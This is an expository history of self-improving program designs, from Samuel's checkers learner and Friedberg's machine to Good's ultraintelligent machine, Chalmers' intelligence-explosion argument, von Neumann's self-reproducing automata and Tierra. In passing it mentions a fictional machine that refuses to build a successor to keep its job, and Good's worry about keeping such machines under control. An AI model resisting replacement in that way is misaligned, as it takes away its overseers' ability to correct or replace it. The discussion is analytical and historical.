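# Early designs for self-improving programs, from Good's ultraintelligent machine to the Gödel machine

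## What a self-improving program is

A self-improving program changes its own code, parameters or rules and works better afterwards. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) traces the idea to Alan Turing, who proposed in 1950 that people write a program to simulate a child's mind and then educate it, since an adult mind would be much harder to write directly. Over the next six decades, researchers produced many designs. Some ran on real machines, others exist only as mathematics, and a few were only described in prose.

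Self-modification is any change that a running program makes to its own code, parameters or rules, whether or not the change helps. Some computer viruses, for example, rewrite their own code only to evade detection software, and don't get better at anything else. Self-modification alone therefore doesn't make a program self-improving, and the designs differ considerably in what they add to it.

### Three programs that forecast the weather

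A simple program might forecast tomorrow's temperature by multiplying today's by one number and adding a second. The next day, it compares the forecast with the actual temperature and adjusts both numbers in the direction that would have reduced the error. A third number, the step size, sets how large the adjustment is. Over some months the forecasts improve, but the program keeps using the same learning rule and step size.

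The two adjustable numbers are the program's policy, the part of a learning system that chooses its actions and that learning can change. In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) writes that traditional learning algorithms improve some limited policy through experience but never improve themselves, because they lie outside the policy.

The program could also have a routine that works on the learning. Once a month, this routine picks a different step size or a different nudging rule, runs the old and new versions over the past month's records, and keeps whichever gives the smaller average error. The program then improves its way of learning as well as its forecasts. The part of a program that works on the task, here the forecasting formula, is usually called the object level, and the part that works on the program itself is called the meta level. The nudging rule already belongs to the meta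 level, and the monthly routine is one level above it.

Nothing improves the monthly routine, though. A programmer could add a yearly routine to tune it, but then nothing would tune the yearly one. However many routines the programmer adds, the last one stays as written. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI whose designs come up later, calls any arrangement in which one component optimizes a different one "non-recursive optimization".

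The solution is to let the program rewrite any part of itself, including the formula, the nudging rule, the monthly routine, and the comparison of average errors that decides which changes stay. But letting it rewrite the comparison creates a problem. Suppose a proposed rewrite replaces "keep the version with the smaller average error" with "keep every new version". Once this rewrite is in place, harmful changes get through as easily as good ones. The only safeguard is the old comparison, which still has to approve the rewrite. But it measures only the errors in last month's forecasts, which the rewrite leaves unchanged. It cannot detect the harm, which lies entirely in the changes that the new test will later let through. A program that can rewrite its own test therefore needs some way to assess a change by its effect on future changes, and much of the theory in this field is an attempt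 to supply one.

Yampolskiy reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for systems that get better at getting better, and in 2015 he knew of no working example. Applying a program to itself is not enough. In his example, a program that speeds up other programs is given its own source code. The first pass might make it 20% faster and the second 3%, and after a few more passes it can't improve itself any further. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) orders current language-model systems in a similar way, by whether a fixed loop improves some product, the loop modifies the agent that does the work, or the process that generates the modifications can itself change.

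### Three questions for every design

For a program with a single task, improvement is easy to define: fewer errors, less time or less memory. As Yampolskiy points out, the definition gives way for general-purpose programs, because a gain in one area can come with a loss in another and it is then unclear whether the new version is better at all. Somebody has to decide what counts, and the decision ends up in the code. This is one reason to put the same three questions to every design:

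- What may the program change?
- What proposes a change?
- What is the acceptance rule, the test that a proposed self-modification must pass before the program keeps it?

Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas*, use a finer version of this scheme, with nine design choices, to sort self-improving agents built on language models. Their formal description of the loop fits older designs just as well. Write A(t) for the whole system in round t. A function P produces a candidate for the next version, a function F attaches feedback to the candidate, and a function R decides what to retain:

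A(t+1) = R( A(t), F( P( A(t) ) ) )

In the monthly routine, P picks a new step size, F computes the average error over the past month and R keeps the version with the smaller error. All three functions stay the same from month to month. In the fully rewritable program, P, F and R are part of A(t), so each round can change the functions used in the next.

Zhou and colleagues observe that two methods may both revise an agent's code but differ in who proposes the revisions and what feedback determines whether they are kept. Yampolskiy contrasts two ways a program could propose revisions. It can search all possible strings of code up to some length and select one that it can prove to be an improvement, or, if it has enough scientific competence, it can engineer a replacement and test it. The first approach is hopelessly slow in practice, and nobody knows whether the second is possible, since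 it requires a system to deliberately invent something more capable than itself.

The question of what a program may change is most pressing for the rule it uses to accept changes. Yampolskiy asks whether the code for a system's goals and verification must stay the same from one generation to the next, and he compares such code to the stretches of DNA that related species share almost unchanged. Leaving this code fixed keeps the standard of improvement stable, but it also means the code itself can never improve.

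### How a program can contain its own description

A program that reasons about rewriting itself needs access to its own text. This seems at first to be impossible without outside help, because a complete description of the program, stored inside it, would have to contain a description of itself, which would have to contain another, and so on without end.

The trick is to store one piece of text and use it twice. An English sentence can do it:

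Write out the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write out the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows the instruction ends up with the same line again. The quoted half contains no copy of the whole. It contains only the instruction, and carrying out the instruction supplies the rest. The same construction works in the programming language Python:

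```
c = 'c = %r; print(c %% c)'; print(c % c)
```

The variable c holds a template with a gap marked %r. The final command fills the gap with the template itself, in quotation marks, turns the doubled percent sign into a single one and prints the result, which matches the program character for character. Programmers call such a program a quine. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) describes a quine's two parts as a data segment, which encodes the template, and an instruction segment, which reads the data and fills it in. John von Neumann's self-reproducing machine is divided in the same way.

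A program can do more with its own text than print it. Kleene's second recursion theorem, which the logician Stephen Kleene proved in 1938, states that for any computable procedure that takes a program's text as an input, there is a program that behaves exactly as if the procedure had received that program's own text. The procedure could count the characters, search for wasteful instructions or propose a rewrite. It could also simulate the program for a fixed number of steps, which lets a program examine part of its own behaviour. Zhang and colleagues base their self-improving programs on this kind of simulation. They note that the theorem proves such programs exist but leaves open whether any current language model works this way.

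Schmidhuber relies on the same fact when he puts a full description of the machine's hardware and starting code inside the starting code. Describing a program while it runs is harder. The instruction pointer, which marks the program's current place in its code, moves on while the program is reading it, so the value read is already out of date. Complete access to a program's code is also not always enough to predict what it will do, because Rice's theorem rules out any general method for deciding questions about how programs behave.

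### Formal systems and proof

The acceptance rule in the weather example is a measurement, but other designs require a proof. A program can check proofs only inside a formal system, which is a set of axioms together with rules of inference that derive theorems from them mechanically. A proof is a finite sequence of statements, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier statements by one of the rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* stresses that an algorithm must be able to tell whether any given statement is an axiom and whether any given sequence is a proof. Checking a proof therefore takes no insight, even if the proof was hard to find.

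The axioms can describe a computer as well as numbers. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, if the instruction pointer of a 64-bit machine holds the number n, no jump is due and n is below the maximum, then the pointer holds n + 1 on the next cycle. Enough axioms of this kind, together with the program's text, make it possible to derive the effect of running a piece of code.

A formal system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. Consistency matters to a program that accepts a change once it is proved to be an improvement, because an inconsistent system proves every statement, including that a ruinous rewrite is an improvement. Soundness, a stronger property, means that everything the system proves is true.

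The weather program shows how consistent axioms can lead to a false theorem. Suppose it has an axiom that the temperature never changes by more than ten degrees from one day to the next. It can then prove that a rewrite that keeps every forecast within ten degrees of today's reading will never increase the error. The reasoning is correct and need not contain any contradiction. But if a cold front then brings a drop of fifteen degrees, the theorem is false. If the program also records the drop as a theorem, the system becomes inconsistent. Schmidhuber mentions using probabilities as one remedy, since a prediction that holds with a probability below one does not contradict the observation that it failed.

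Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem states that no consistent formal system containing a certain amount of elementary arithmetic can prove its own consistency, though other systems may be able to prove it. A program that reasons only in one such system therefore cannot prove that the system is consistent. Because of a related theorem by Martin Löb, it is also difficult for the program to justify trusting a successor that reasons in the same way.

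### Utility and hidden constants

To prove that a rewrite is an improvement, the program needs an exact statement of what improvement means. A utility function provides one. It is a formula that assigns a number to each outcome, and the system tries to make the number as large as possible. Schmidhuber's standard example adds up future rewards:

u(s, Env) = E[ r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T) | s, Env ]

Here s is the state of the machine, Env the state of its surroundings, r(t) the reward at the present moment t, and T the end of the machine's life. E is the expected value, an average over the possible futures weighted by their probabilities. For the weather program, the reward on a given day could be minus the forecast error. Suppose a rewrite makes the program miss one forecast, which counts as ten degrees of extra error, and afterwards reduces the error by half a degree a day. The rewrite is an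 improvement only if the program has more than twenty days left to run.

A utility function of this kind penalizes the use of real time. Much of the theory of algorithms uses a coarser measure, O() notation, which describes how running time grows with the size of the problem, ignoring constant factors. A method takes O(n) time if, for all large enough n, it needs at most c times n steps for some fixed number c, the constant hidden in the notation. For n days of weather records, a method that takes a million times n steps is in a better class than one that takes n² steps, but it is faster only when the records cover more than a million days, or roughly 2,700 years.

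Several designs come with a proof that they are asymptotically optimal, meaning that they are slower than the best method by at most a constant factor, which can be of any size. Schmidhuber puts the typical constant far above 10 to the power 1000 for universal search, Leonid Levin's scheme for trying out programs according to a fixed allocation of time.

### The designs in order of date

- Late 1940s: John von Neumann's self-reproducing automaton, which builds a copy of itself from a stored description.
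- 1958: Richard Friedberg's learning machine, which alters single instructions in a short program.
- 1959: Arthur Samuel's checkers program, which adjusts its own formula for scoring positions.
- 1965: I. J. Good's ultraintelligent machine, which designs machines better than itself.
- 1973: Leonid Levin's universal search, which divides running time among all possible programs.
- 1976: Douglas Lenat's AM, which looks for mathematical concepts with the help of heuristics, rules of thumb that suggest what to try next without guaranteeing success.
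- 1980: Richard Weyhrauch's FOL, a reasoning system that can also reason about its own theories.
- Early 1980s: Lenat's Eurisko, which looks for new heuristics as well as new concepts.
- 1982: Brian Cantwell Smith's 3-Lisp, a programming language in which a program can inspect and alter the process that runs it.
- Around 1990: Thomas Ray's Tierra, a simulated computer in which self-copying programs mutate and compete.
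- Mid-1990s: Jürgen Schmidhuber's success-story algorithm, which undoes self-modifications that did not speed up the intake of reward.
- 2001: Eliezer Yudkowsky's seed AI, a program that people build to be just capable enough to take over its own redesign.
- 2002: Schmidhuber's Optimal Ordered Problem Solver, or OOPS, which reuses solutions to earlier problems in a universal search.
- 2003: Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which rewrites itself once it has proved the rewrite useful.
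- 2013: Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff's tiling agents, whose decision rule approves building a successor with the same decision rule and goals.

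## Good's ultraintelligent machine and the learning machines of its time

In the same 1950 paper, Turing addressed a puzzle about his child machine, which people would educate instead of programming in full. A machine's rules should determine how it will react whatever has happened to it before, so it is hard to see how learning could change them. Turing answered that learning changes only lesser, temporary rules, and he compared the arrangement to the Constitution of the United States. He taught a small experimental machine a few things, but he admitted that his teaching method was too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a real success.

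Finding a good child machine was a separate job, in which people would make the changes. Turing likened the search to evolution, with the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection. He expected it to be faster than evolution, because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can often think of a change to fix it. According to Muehlenbein, in *Artificial Intelligence and Neural Networks*, John von Neumann doubted that learning from a teacher could produce artificial intelligence, and concentrated on other problems, including self-reproducing automata.

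### Samuel's checkers program

Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, reported in 1959 that a program could learn, in eight to ten hours of machine time, to play better checkers than the person who wrote it. The program looked at least three moves ahead and scored the position at the end of each line of play. It then worked backwards to score the current position, assuming that it would always pick the highest score available and that its opponent would pick the lowest.

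The scores came from a polynomial, here mostly a weighted sum:

score = w × (piece advantage) + c₁f₁ + c₂f₂ + … + c₁₆f₁₆

Each f is the difference between the two sides in some property of the position, such as how freely the pieces can move. Each c is the weight of that term, which the program had to find for itself.

The program had no correct scores to learn from, so Samuel used the look-ahead score to correct the polynomial. The further ahead a program looks, the less it matters that its polynomial is crude. Suppose the polynomial gives a position 4 points, and on the program's next turn the look-ahead gives 10. Samuel called the difference of 6 delta. A positive delta suggests that the terms that raised the first score deserved more weight and the terms that lowered it deserved less. For each term, the program kept a running correlation between the sign of its contribution and the sign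 of delta, and it set the weights from these correlations in powers of two. A term whose correlation was three times another's received eight times the weight.

The program could also replace terms. Samuel supplied 38, with 16 in use and 22 in reserve. After each move, the program marked the term with the lowest correlation. When a term had eight marks, the program moved it to the bottom of the reserve list and replaced it with the term at the top. On average, a rejected term got another chance after 176 moves.

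Samuel's program decided whether to accept changes to its polynomial by playing against itself as two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha adjusted its polynomial after every move, while Beta kept the same one for a whole game. If Alpha won, Beta took over Alpha's polynomial. If Beta won, Alpha received a black mark, and after three black marks the program set the weight of Alpha's leading term to zero. Samuel wanted this large change because a process of small improvements can get stuck at settings that every small change makes worse, even though much better settings exist elsewhere.

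The program's learning was unstable at first. In a test series of 28 games, it discarded 29 different terms, and at least 20 different terms had the largest weight at some point.

Several parts of the program stayed fixed as it learned. Samuel set the piece-advantage term by hand because it defined the task. With the sign of that term reversed, the program would have learned to play give-away checkers, in which the aim is to lose all one's pieces. He also chose the eight marks, the three black marks and the rule for turning correlations into weights. In early versions the weights swung back and forth because the program was comparing a new score with one computed before its latest corrections. Samuel had to find and repair this fault himself, since the program had no means of doing so.

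He also drew up the list of terms himself. He considered having the program generate its own terms, but knew of no satisfactory way to do it. In a 1967 sequel, he replaced the polynomial with tables that captured how terms interact, and wrote that getting the program to generate its own terms still looked as distant as it had in 1959.

Oliver Selfridge, a researcher at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, had described one possible method at a conference in 1958. His Pandemonium was a design that used many small units, which he called demons, to recognize patterns such as hand-sent Morse code. Each low-level demon computes one feature of the input, each higher one adds up the weighted evidence from these features for one possible answer, and a final demon picks the answer with the largest total. Learning adjusts the weights, much as in Samuel's program. Pandemonium would also delete the feature demons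 that contributed least and make new ones, either by altering a survivor at random or by combining two. Much of this was still a plan when Selfridge presented it.

### Friedberg's machine and the problem of credit

Samuel's program changed numbers in a formula, while Richard Friedberg wanted a machine that would change instructions. The Harvard Crimson reported his argument at the time: if machines are ever to translate languages or practise a profession, people must either reduce these activities to an exact science or build machines that can do things without precise directions.

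In the summer of 1957, Friedberg used an IBM 704 to simulate a very simple computer named Herman, together with a "teacher" and a "learner". Herman ran programs of 64 instructions. A typical task was to take two bits and put a 1 in a certain place if both were 1, and a 0 otherwise. Friedberg proposed a procedure that tries many programs and, for each of the 64 locations, favours the instruction that has most often accompanied success.

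The machine learned some extremely simple tasks, but it took about a thousand times longer than picking whole programs at random would have.

Friedberg, Dunham and North (1959), in *A Learning Machine*, tried to improve on this. After several changes, and with some useful instructions supplied at the start, the machine did only a little worse than chance. They also ran machines that did not score individual instructions, and concluded from the comparison that scoring could help. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, disagreed in 1961, arguing that each improvement merely made the search take larger random steps, which would bring any bad search closer to chance. He wanted to see results better than chance before crediting the learning mechanism.

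Minsky saw two problems with the machine. First, it changed one instruction at a time, and in most programs a single change turns one failure into another, which gives the search no direction. Second, it had no sound way to distribute credit for a success, which he called the credit-assignment problem. Suppose a task needs four instructions that work together. When a program with all four succeeds, the other 60 instructions receive the same credit, although they did nothing. When a program has only three of the four and fails, those three get no credit. An instruction has no merit by itself, and Minsky thought that credit could only go to groups of instructions that perform a function together.

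The one clear success in the 1959 experiments came from dividing a problem into parts and solving them in sequence. This method did not score instructions. If each of two independent parts takes 300,000 random trials on average, solving them one after the other takes about 600,000 trials, whereas getting both right in the same trial takes 300,000 times 300,000, or 90 billion.

### Procedures of type II

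I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Turing as a wartime codebreaker, gave a lecture at IBM in December 1958. The printed version, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959), deals largely with the perceptron, Frank Rosenblatt's network of simplified artificial neurons. It also gives a definition of learning that distinguishes levels that Samuel and Friedberg had not named.

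An organization with an aim has some procedure for pursuing it. The organization learns if it modifies this procedure through experience in a way that tends to improve it. The method of modification is also a procedure, which Good called a procedure of type II. Learning of type II means improving the type II procedure through experience, "and so on". In Samuel's program, the polynomial belongs to the ordinary procedure, and the rule that adjusts its weights is of type II. The program therefore learned, but Samuel did all the learning of type II himself.

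Good conjectured that successive layers of the brain's cortex correspond to some extent to higher and higher types. He had no method for making a machine reach these higher types, but he identified one thing it would need, which was a way to detect improvements in how it classified its experiences. An automaton that could do this could reward itself, and could then sometimes improve without responding outwardly to stimuli. Detecting an improvement is the difficult part. When the experiences are points that fall into clusters, statistics can measure how well a classification separates them. For anything more general, Good wanted a measure of simplicity, so that the machine could give simple hypotheses a higher initial probability and revise it as evidence came in. He thought the machine had to have such a measure, even if it was far from the best one.

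Near the end of the lecture, Good imagined a machine, costing perhaps $100,000,000, that people could use to design a better machine. He predicted that an "explosion" would follow, with machines taking over all the problems of science and technology. The result might be a utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem. He said the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings.

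Good also expected little warning. He thought no mechanical brain would be really useful until it was near a critical size, so there would be only a very short time between having no very good machine and having a great many excellent ones. This gave him an unusual reason to favour programs that simulated intelligence on ordinary computers. Such programs might be useful earlier, which would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt. He guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, which puts it between about 1972 and 1989. The guess assumed success within a century, which he considered more likely than not.

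### The ultraintelligent machine

The better-known version of the argument is in Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argues, such a machine could design still better ones, and there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

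The proviso is odd because it relies on the machine itself to tell people how to control it, so they must be able to trust its advice before they can control it. Good also applies the condition only to the first machine. He doesn't explain why a docile machine would design docile successors, or how anyone could check that it had.

Good discussed whether a machine would want a successor. He mentioned a science-fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it doesn't want to lose its job. Good replied that such a machine could still improve itself "out of all recognition" by acquiring new equipment. Self-modification appears in his argument only here, as an alternative to building a new machine.

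Good also considered the economics. A colleague had said on television that building a machine with human intelligence was pointless because it is easier to produce people in the usual way. Good agreed that a machine of merely average intelligence would be uneconomic, but thought it fairly probable that an ultraintelligent one could be built for twice the cost. He cited an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least 100,000 million pounds to the world, and suggested that the machine would be worth a million times as much, or one "megakeynes", though he conceded that this value could be positive or negative.

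### A theory of the brain in place of a program

Most of the paper is about the brain. Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain a very large artificial neural network and to be "ultraparallel", with huge numbers of parts working at once. He put the number of neurons in the human cortex at about five billion and thought computers might eventually pulse a million times faster than neurons. At that speed, a machine that updated five billion artificial neurons one at a time would still be 5,000 times slower than a cortex that updates them all together. Good left some room for doubt, because the brain may spend much of its activity compensating for unreliable neurons, and a machine with reliable parts would need less of that activity. To connect so many artificial neurons, he suggested fitting them with tiny radio transmitters and receivers.

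Good used a "subassembly" theory to explain how such a network could think. The psychologist Donald Hebb had proposed that a word or an idea corresponds to a cell assembly, a large group of neurons that are active together for about half a second. An active assembly damps activity in the rest of the cortex. Good added subassemblies, smaller and more tightly connected groups that typically stay active for about ten seconds after their assembly breaks up. The subassemblies that are still active, the current assembly and the input from the senses together determine which assembly becomes active next.

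His example is a man who recites hundreds of digits of pi. If the man has one assembly for each of the ten digits, the digit he has just recited can't determine the next, because a 6, for instance, isn't always followed by a 5. The last six digits are usually enough, as when 415926 leads to 5. According to the theory, each of the last six assemblies leaves subassemblies behind, and these die out at different speeds. The mixture still active depends on which digits came recently and in what order, so it can select the next one.

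Good used the same mechanism to explain meaning. The meaning of a statement to a listener consists, roughly, of the subassemblies that it leaves active, since these change which thoughts are likely to follow. Storing meanings also saves space. If every proposition can be worded in a hundred ways, linking two propositions by their wordings takes 10,000 links, while linking them by meaning takes one. The idea was attractive for a designer because a network might learn meanings as a child does, through reward and punishment, before anyone had solved the theoretical problems of semantics.

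The paper gives a learning rule for artificial synapses, the connections between neurons. Each synapse has a strength that can take only certain values. When the synapse contributes to a success, its strength has a small probability of moving up one step, and when it goes unused for some time, a small probability of moving down one. The probabilities are small because if every use counted, the strengths would change too quickly for the machine to be useful.

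This rule is a type II procedure in the terms of the 1959 lecture, and nothing in the paper changes the rule. Good said at the outset that he would offer no blueprint. He argued for what would follow from a sufficiently capable machine and gave a theory of how a brain might work, but he described no program that proposes a redesign of itself and no test that the redesign must pass.

Good predicted that an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not exist before the end of the twentieth century. None did, but this doesn't affect his argument, which only concerns what happens once such a machine exists.

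### The argument in numbered steps

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, set out the argument in separate parts so that a critic has to say which one is wrong. He uses AI for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, AI+ for one more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and AI++ for one that exceeds the most intelligent person by at least as much as that person exceeds a mouse.

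1. There will be AI.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. Therefore, there will be AI++.

Each step holds only if there are no "defeaters", meaning anything that keeps a system from using its ability to create intelligent systems, such as disasters, lack of interest or deliberate prevention. Chalmers allows centuries for the first premise, and by "soon after" he means within decades.

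He supports the first premise by arguing that blind evolution produced human intelligence, so people, who can plan ahead, should be able to produce it too. The second premise depends on how people make AI. Programmers can usually improve a program or a learning method further, but improving the copying process doesn't make a perfect copy of a human brain more intelligent. Copied brains might still help people search for a method they can extend.

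Good's reasoning supports the third premise, which Chalmers splits into smaller steps. The first AI+ machine is AI₁, its creator is AI₀, and δ is the difference in intelligence between them. Unless there is a defeater, each machine creates another that exceeds it by at least δ. Enough of these increases add up to AI++.

The middle step needs what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Good's wording makes this easy to miss. Suppose people built AI₁ and it is a better designer than any of them, meaning that it can design a better machine than the best they could. AI₁ can then design a machine better than itself, since it is one of the machines people could design. The same reasoning applies to AI₂ and every later machine. But this shows only that each machine is better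 than the last, and the gains could shrink at each step so that the total improvement stays small.

### When the gains shrink and when they grow

Give the first machine 100 points on some scale of intelligence, and suppose that its successor gains 10. If every later gain is r times the one before it, the level after n generations is:

100 + 10 × (1 + r + r² + … + rⁿ⁻¹)

With r = 0.5, the gains are 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, and the machines reach 110, 115, 117.5 and 118.75. Every machine improves on its designer, but none reaches 120. With r = 1.1, each gain is a tenth larger than the last, and the levels rise without limit, starting with 110, 121 and 133.1.

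| Each gain compared with the last | After 10 generations | After 50 generations | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half as large (r = 0.5) | 120.0 | 120.0 | 120 |
| 10% smaller (r = 0.9) | 165 | 199 | 200 |
| The same (r = 1) | 200 | 600 | none |
| 10% larger (r = 1.1) | 259 | 11,739 | none |

An intelligence explosion in Good's sense requires large total gains in a reasonable number of generations, whether or not there is a limit. With r = 0.99, the limit is 1,100 points, which might be far beyond any human being. With gains of 10, 10/2, 10/3, 10/4 and so on, the level has no limit but takes more than 12,000 generations to rise from 100 to 200.

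Chalmers describes a "speed explosion", an idea he credits to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff, in which each generation also runs twice as fast as the one before. If the first redesign takes two years, the next takes one, then six months, and infinitely many generations fit into four years unless physical limits prevent it. Faster generations don't remove a limit on intelligence. With r = 0.5, the machines would approach 120 points within four years instead of over a much longer period. Chalmers replies that a modest gain in intelligence combined with a very large gain in speed would still have some of the effects of an explosion.

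These figures depend on how intelligence is measured, and it has no agreed unit. Growth of 10% per generation on one scale becomes growth in equal steps on a logarithmic scale. Chalmers therefore accepts only scales that fit ordinary judgements of intelligence reasonably well. He also offers a version of the argument that does not rely on general intelligence. It requires a capacity, such as programming ability, that people can give to a system in greater measure than they have themselves. Increases in this capacity must also bring proportionate increases in the ability to create systems with still more of it. If each generation has at least 10% more of the capacity than the last, 49 generations are enough for a hundredfold increase. Chalmers leaves open whether other abilities depend on it closely enough to grow with it. Greater programming skill might, for example, increase scientific skill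 but not wisdom.

Chalmers regards diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious obstacle of this structural kind, although he thinks progress is more likely to stop because people or machines choose not to continue. He expects large returns because small differences in design ability can have large effects. He points out that Turing helped to invent the computer, while an average person would have designed nothing important. This comparison shows a large return at one point on the scale, among people who could draw on the same mathematics and engineering. It doesn't show that a machine well above Turing would get as large a return from the next improvement, which is where r in the formula matters. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2022) argues that the growth assumptions are scientifically implausible. This dispute was taken up in more detail in later arguments about self-redesigning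 programs.

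## Self-replicating automata and evolved programs

Good assumed that one machine could build a better one. John von Neumann had already asked whether a machine can build its equal, in lectures at the University of Illinois in December 1949. The lectures appeared after his death in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (von Neumann, 1966), which Arthur Burks edited and completed.

Von Neumann concluded that a machine with more than a certain number of parts can build others at least as complicated as itself, while a machine below that threshold can build only simpler ones. He was trying to reconcile two arguments that both seemed obvious. A machine that makes another must hold a full description of the product as well as rules for making it, so it should always be the more complicated of the two. But living things produce offspring as complicated as themselves, and over the ages their descendants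 have become more complicated. He guessed that the threshold was in the millions of parts, but admitted that nobody had yet properly defined "complication".

### The constructor, the copier and the tape

In von Neumann's first model, a machine floats among an unlimited supply of loose parts. There are about a dozen kinds, including switches, rigid girders, "muscles" that contract, and tools that weld and cut. A string of binary digits can describe any machine made of these parts. The string can itself be a chain of girders, with a side piece for each 1 and none for each 0, which serves as the machine's tape. Write φ(X) for the tape that describes machine X. The design has three working units:

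- A, the constructor, reads φ(X) and builds X from loose parts, using up the tape as it goes.
- B, the copier, takes any tape and turns it into two identical ones.
- C, the controller, switches the other two on and off.

C first starts B, which produces two copies of φ(X). It then starts A, which builds X and uses up one copy. Finally, C ties the remaining copy to X and cuts the pair loose. If X is the machine A + B + C itself, the result is:

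(A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C) → (A + B + C) and (A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C)

The offspring has a tape and can reproduce in turn. The parent has lost its tape, and Burks pointed out that B must make three copies for the parent to keep one. Von Neumann stressed that the argument isn't circular, since A, B and C work for any X and he defined them before choosing X.

The machine uses the tape twice, just as a quine uses its template twice. A follows the instructions on the tape, and B copies the tape without interpreting it, so the tape doesn't need to describe itself. In von Neumann's later model, which replaces floating parts with a grid of square cells, a machine's description takes up more than twice as many cells as the machine, so the machine could not contain it. This doesn't prevent self-replication, because a copier of fixed size can copy a tape of any length.

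Von Neumann used a tape because it doesn't change while it is being inspected. To copy a working machine directly, a copier would have to probe each part and observe how it reacts, and the machine would respond to the probing and change as a result.

### Why a change to the tape can be inherited

The tape can also describe a fourth unit, D, which does some other job. Von Neumann considered what happens when one element of the machine or its tape changes at random. If the change is in A, B or C, the machine usually fails to reproduce. If it is in the part of the tape that describes A, B or C, the offspring is sterile. But if it is in the part that describes D, the machine builds offspring with a modified unit, D′. B also copies the altered tape, so later generations have D′ as well. A can build whatever the tape describes, so D′ may be more complicated than D.

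*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* quotes an objection that a constructor able to build anything is "absurdly overkill" for self-replication. According to the lecture notes *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, von Neumann knew this, but he wanted the minimum needed for machines that can evolve, not just replicate as crystals do. He showed that inherited gains in complexity are possible, but not that they will occur. He left open whether evolution would lead to more efficient machines, because he had no satisfactory definition of efficiency.

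Von Neumann died before finishing his grid model, in which each cell can be in one of 29 states. Pesavento (1995) notes in *von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Machine* that Edgar Codd later used fewer states but needed a more complex constructor.

### Barricelli's number organisms

Evolution ran on a computer long before anyone completed von Neumann's design. Nils Aall Barricelli, a mathematical biologist, came to the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton in 1953 at von Neumann's invitation. On the night of 3 March, as Dyson recounts in *Barricelli's Universe*, he filled a small computer memory with random numbers drawn from a shuffled pack of cards. The numbers then reproduced according to fixed rules.

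Barricelli described these runs in *Numerical Examples of Evolutionary Processes*, which appeared in Italian in 1954 and in English translation in 2026. He argued that reproduction, mutation and survival of the fittest are not enough to start a process like biological evolution. He added symbiosis by choosing rules under which numbers had to associate with others to reproduce. According to the Institute for Advanced Study's *Nils A. Barricelli*, parasites appeared in the runs, and dominant species stayed the same for many generations before others suddenly replaced them. Barricelli cautioned in *Numerical testing of evolution theories* that his organisms were not alive in the usual sense. Ashford, Cvjetko and colleagues (2026) revisited these organisms at a workshop in Copenhagen.

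### Tierra

In Barricelli's runs, the rules of the simulation did the copying, but Thomas Ray, a biologist at the University of Delaware, wanted programs that copied themselves. In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, Ray (1991) argued that a simulation with a fixed fitness function, a formula that scores each candidate, is a dead end. Programs that replicate on their own can evolve ways to exploit one another that no programmer would think of.

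Ordinary machine code is poorly suited to evolving programs because almost every random change breaks it. Ray therefore designed a virtual computer, Tierra, with only 32 instructions and no numerical addresses. To jump to another piece of code, a program gives a short pattern of 0s and 1s, and the processor searches nearby for the complementary pattern. The virtual computer was also a precaution, since programs that evolved in real machine code might become viruses that are hard to eradicate.

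Ray placed a single handwritten program of 80 instructions in a memory with room for 60,000. The program finds its own beginning and end, calculates its length, reserves a block of that size and copies itself into the block. All programs take turns on the processor. Once memory is 80% full, a routine called the reaper starts removing programs, generally the oldest and most error-prone first. Programs can read and run one another's code but cannot overwrite it. Random bit flips provide the mutations.

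A single flipped bit can produce a parasite. In the ancestor, the pattern 1100 marks the start of the copying routine and 1110 marks the end of the program. If a flip turns the first pattern into the second, the program measures itself as 45 instructions long and produces a daughter without a copying routine. When the daughter calls the missing routine, the processor finds one in a neighbouring program and runs it. The daughter can reproduce as long as a neighbour has the routine.

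Some programs of 79 instructions resisted the parasites, but a 51-instruction parasite then overcame their resistance. Other programs, called hyper-parasites, took over the parasites' processors. When a parasite runs a hyper-parasite's copying routine, the routine keeps control and loads the hyper-parasite's location and size into the parasite's processor, which copies the hyper-parasite from then on. Ray found that this drove the parasites to extinction.

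Programs that could reproduce without a host also became shorter. The university's magazine, Messenger, reported that the smallest had 22 instructions and reproduced almost six times as fast as the ancestor. Ray's settings influenced this trend. Short programs have an advantage if every program gets the same amount of processor time, but Ray could also allocate time in proportion to length or favour long programs.

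### Avida and the EQU function

Programs in Tierra had no task besides reproduction. Avida, a later system of the same type, gives extra processor time to programs that also compute something useful. *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) uses Avida to study how a complicated ability evolves.

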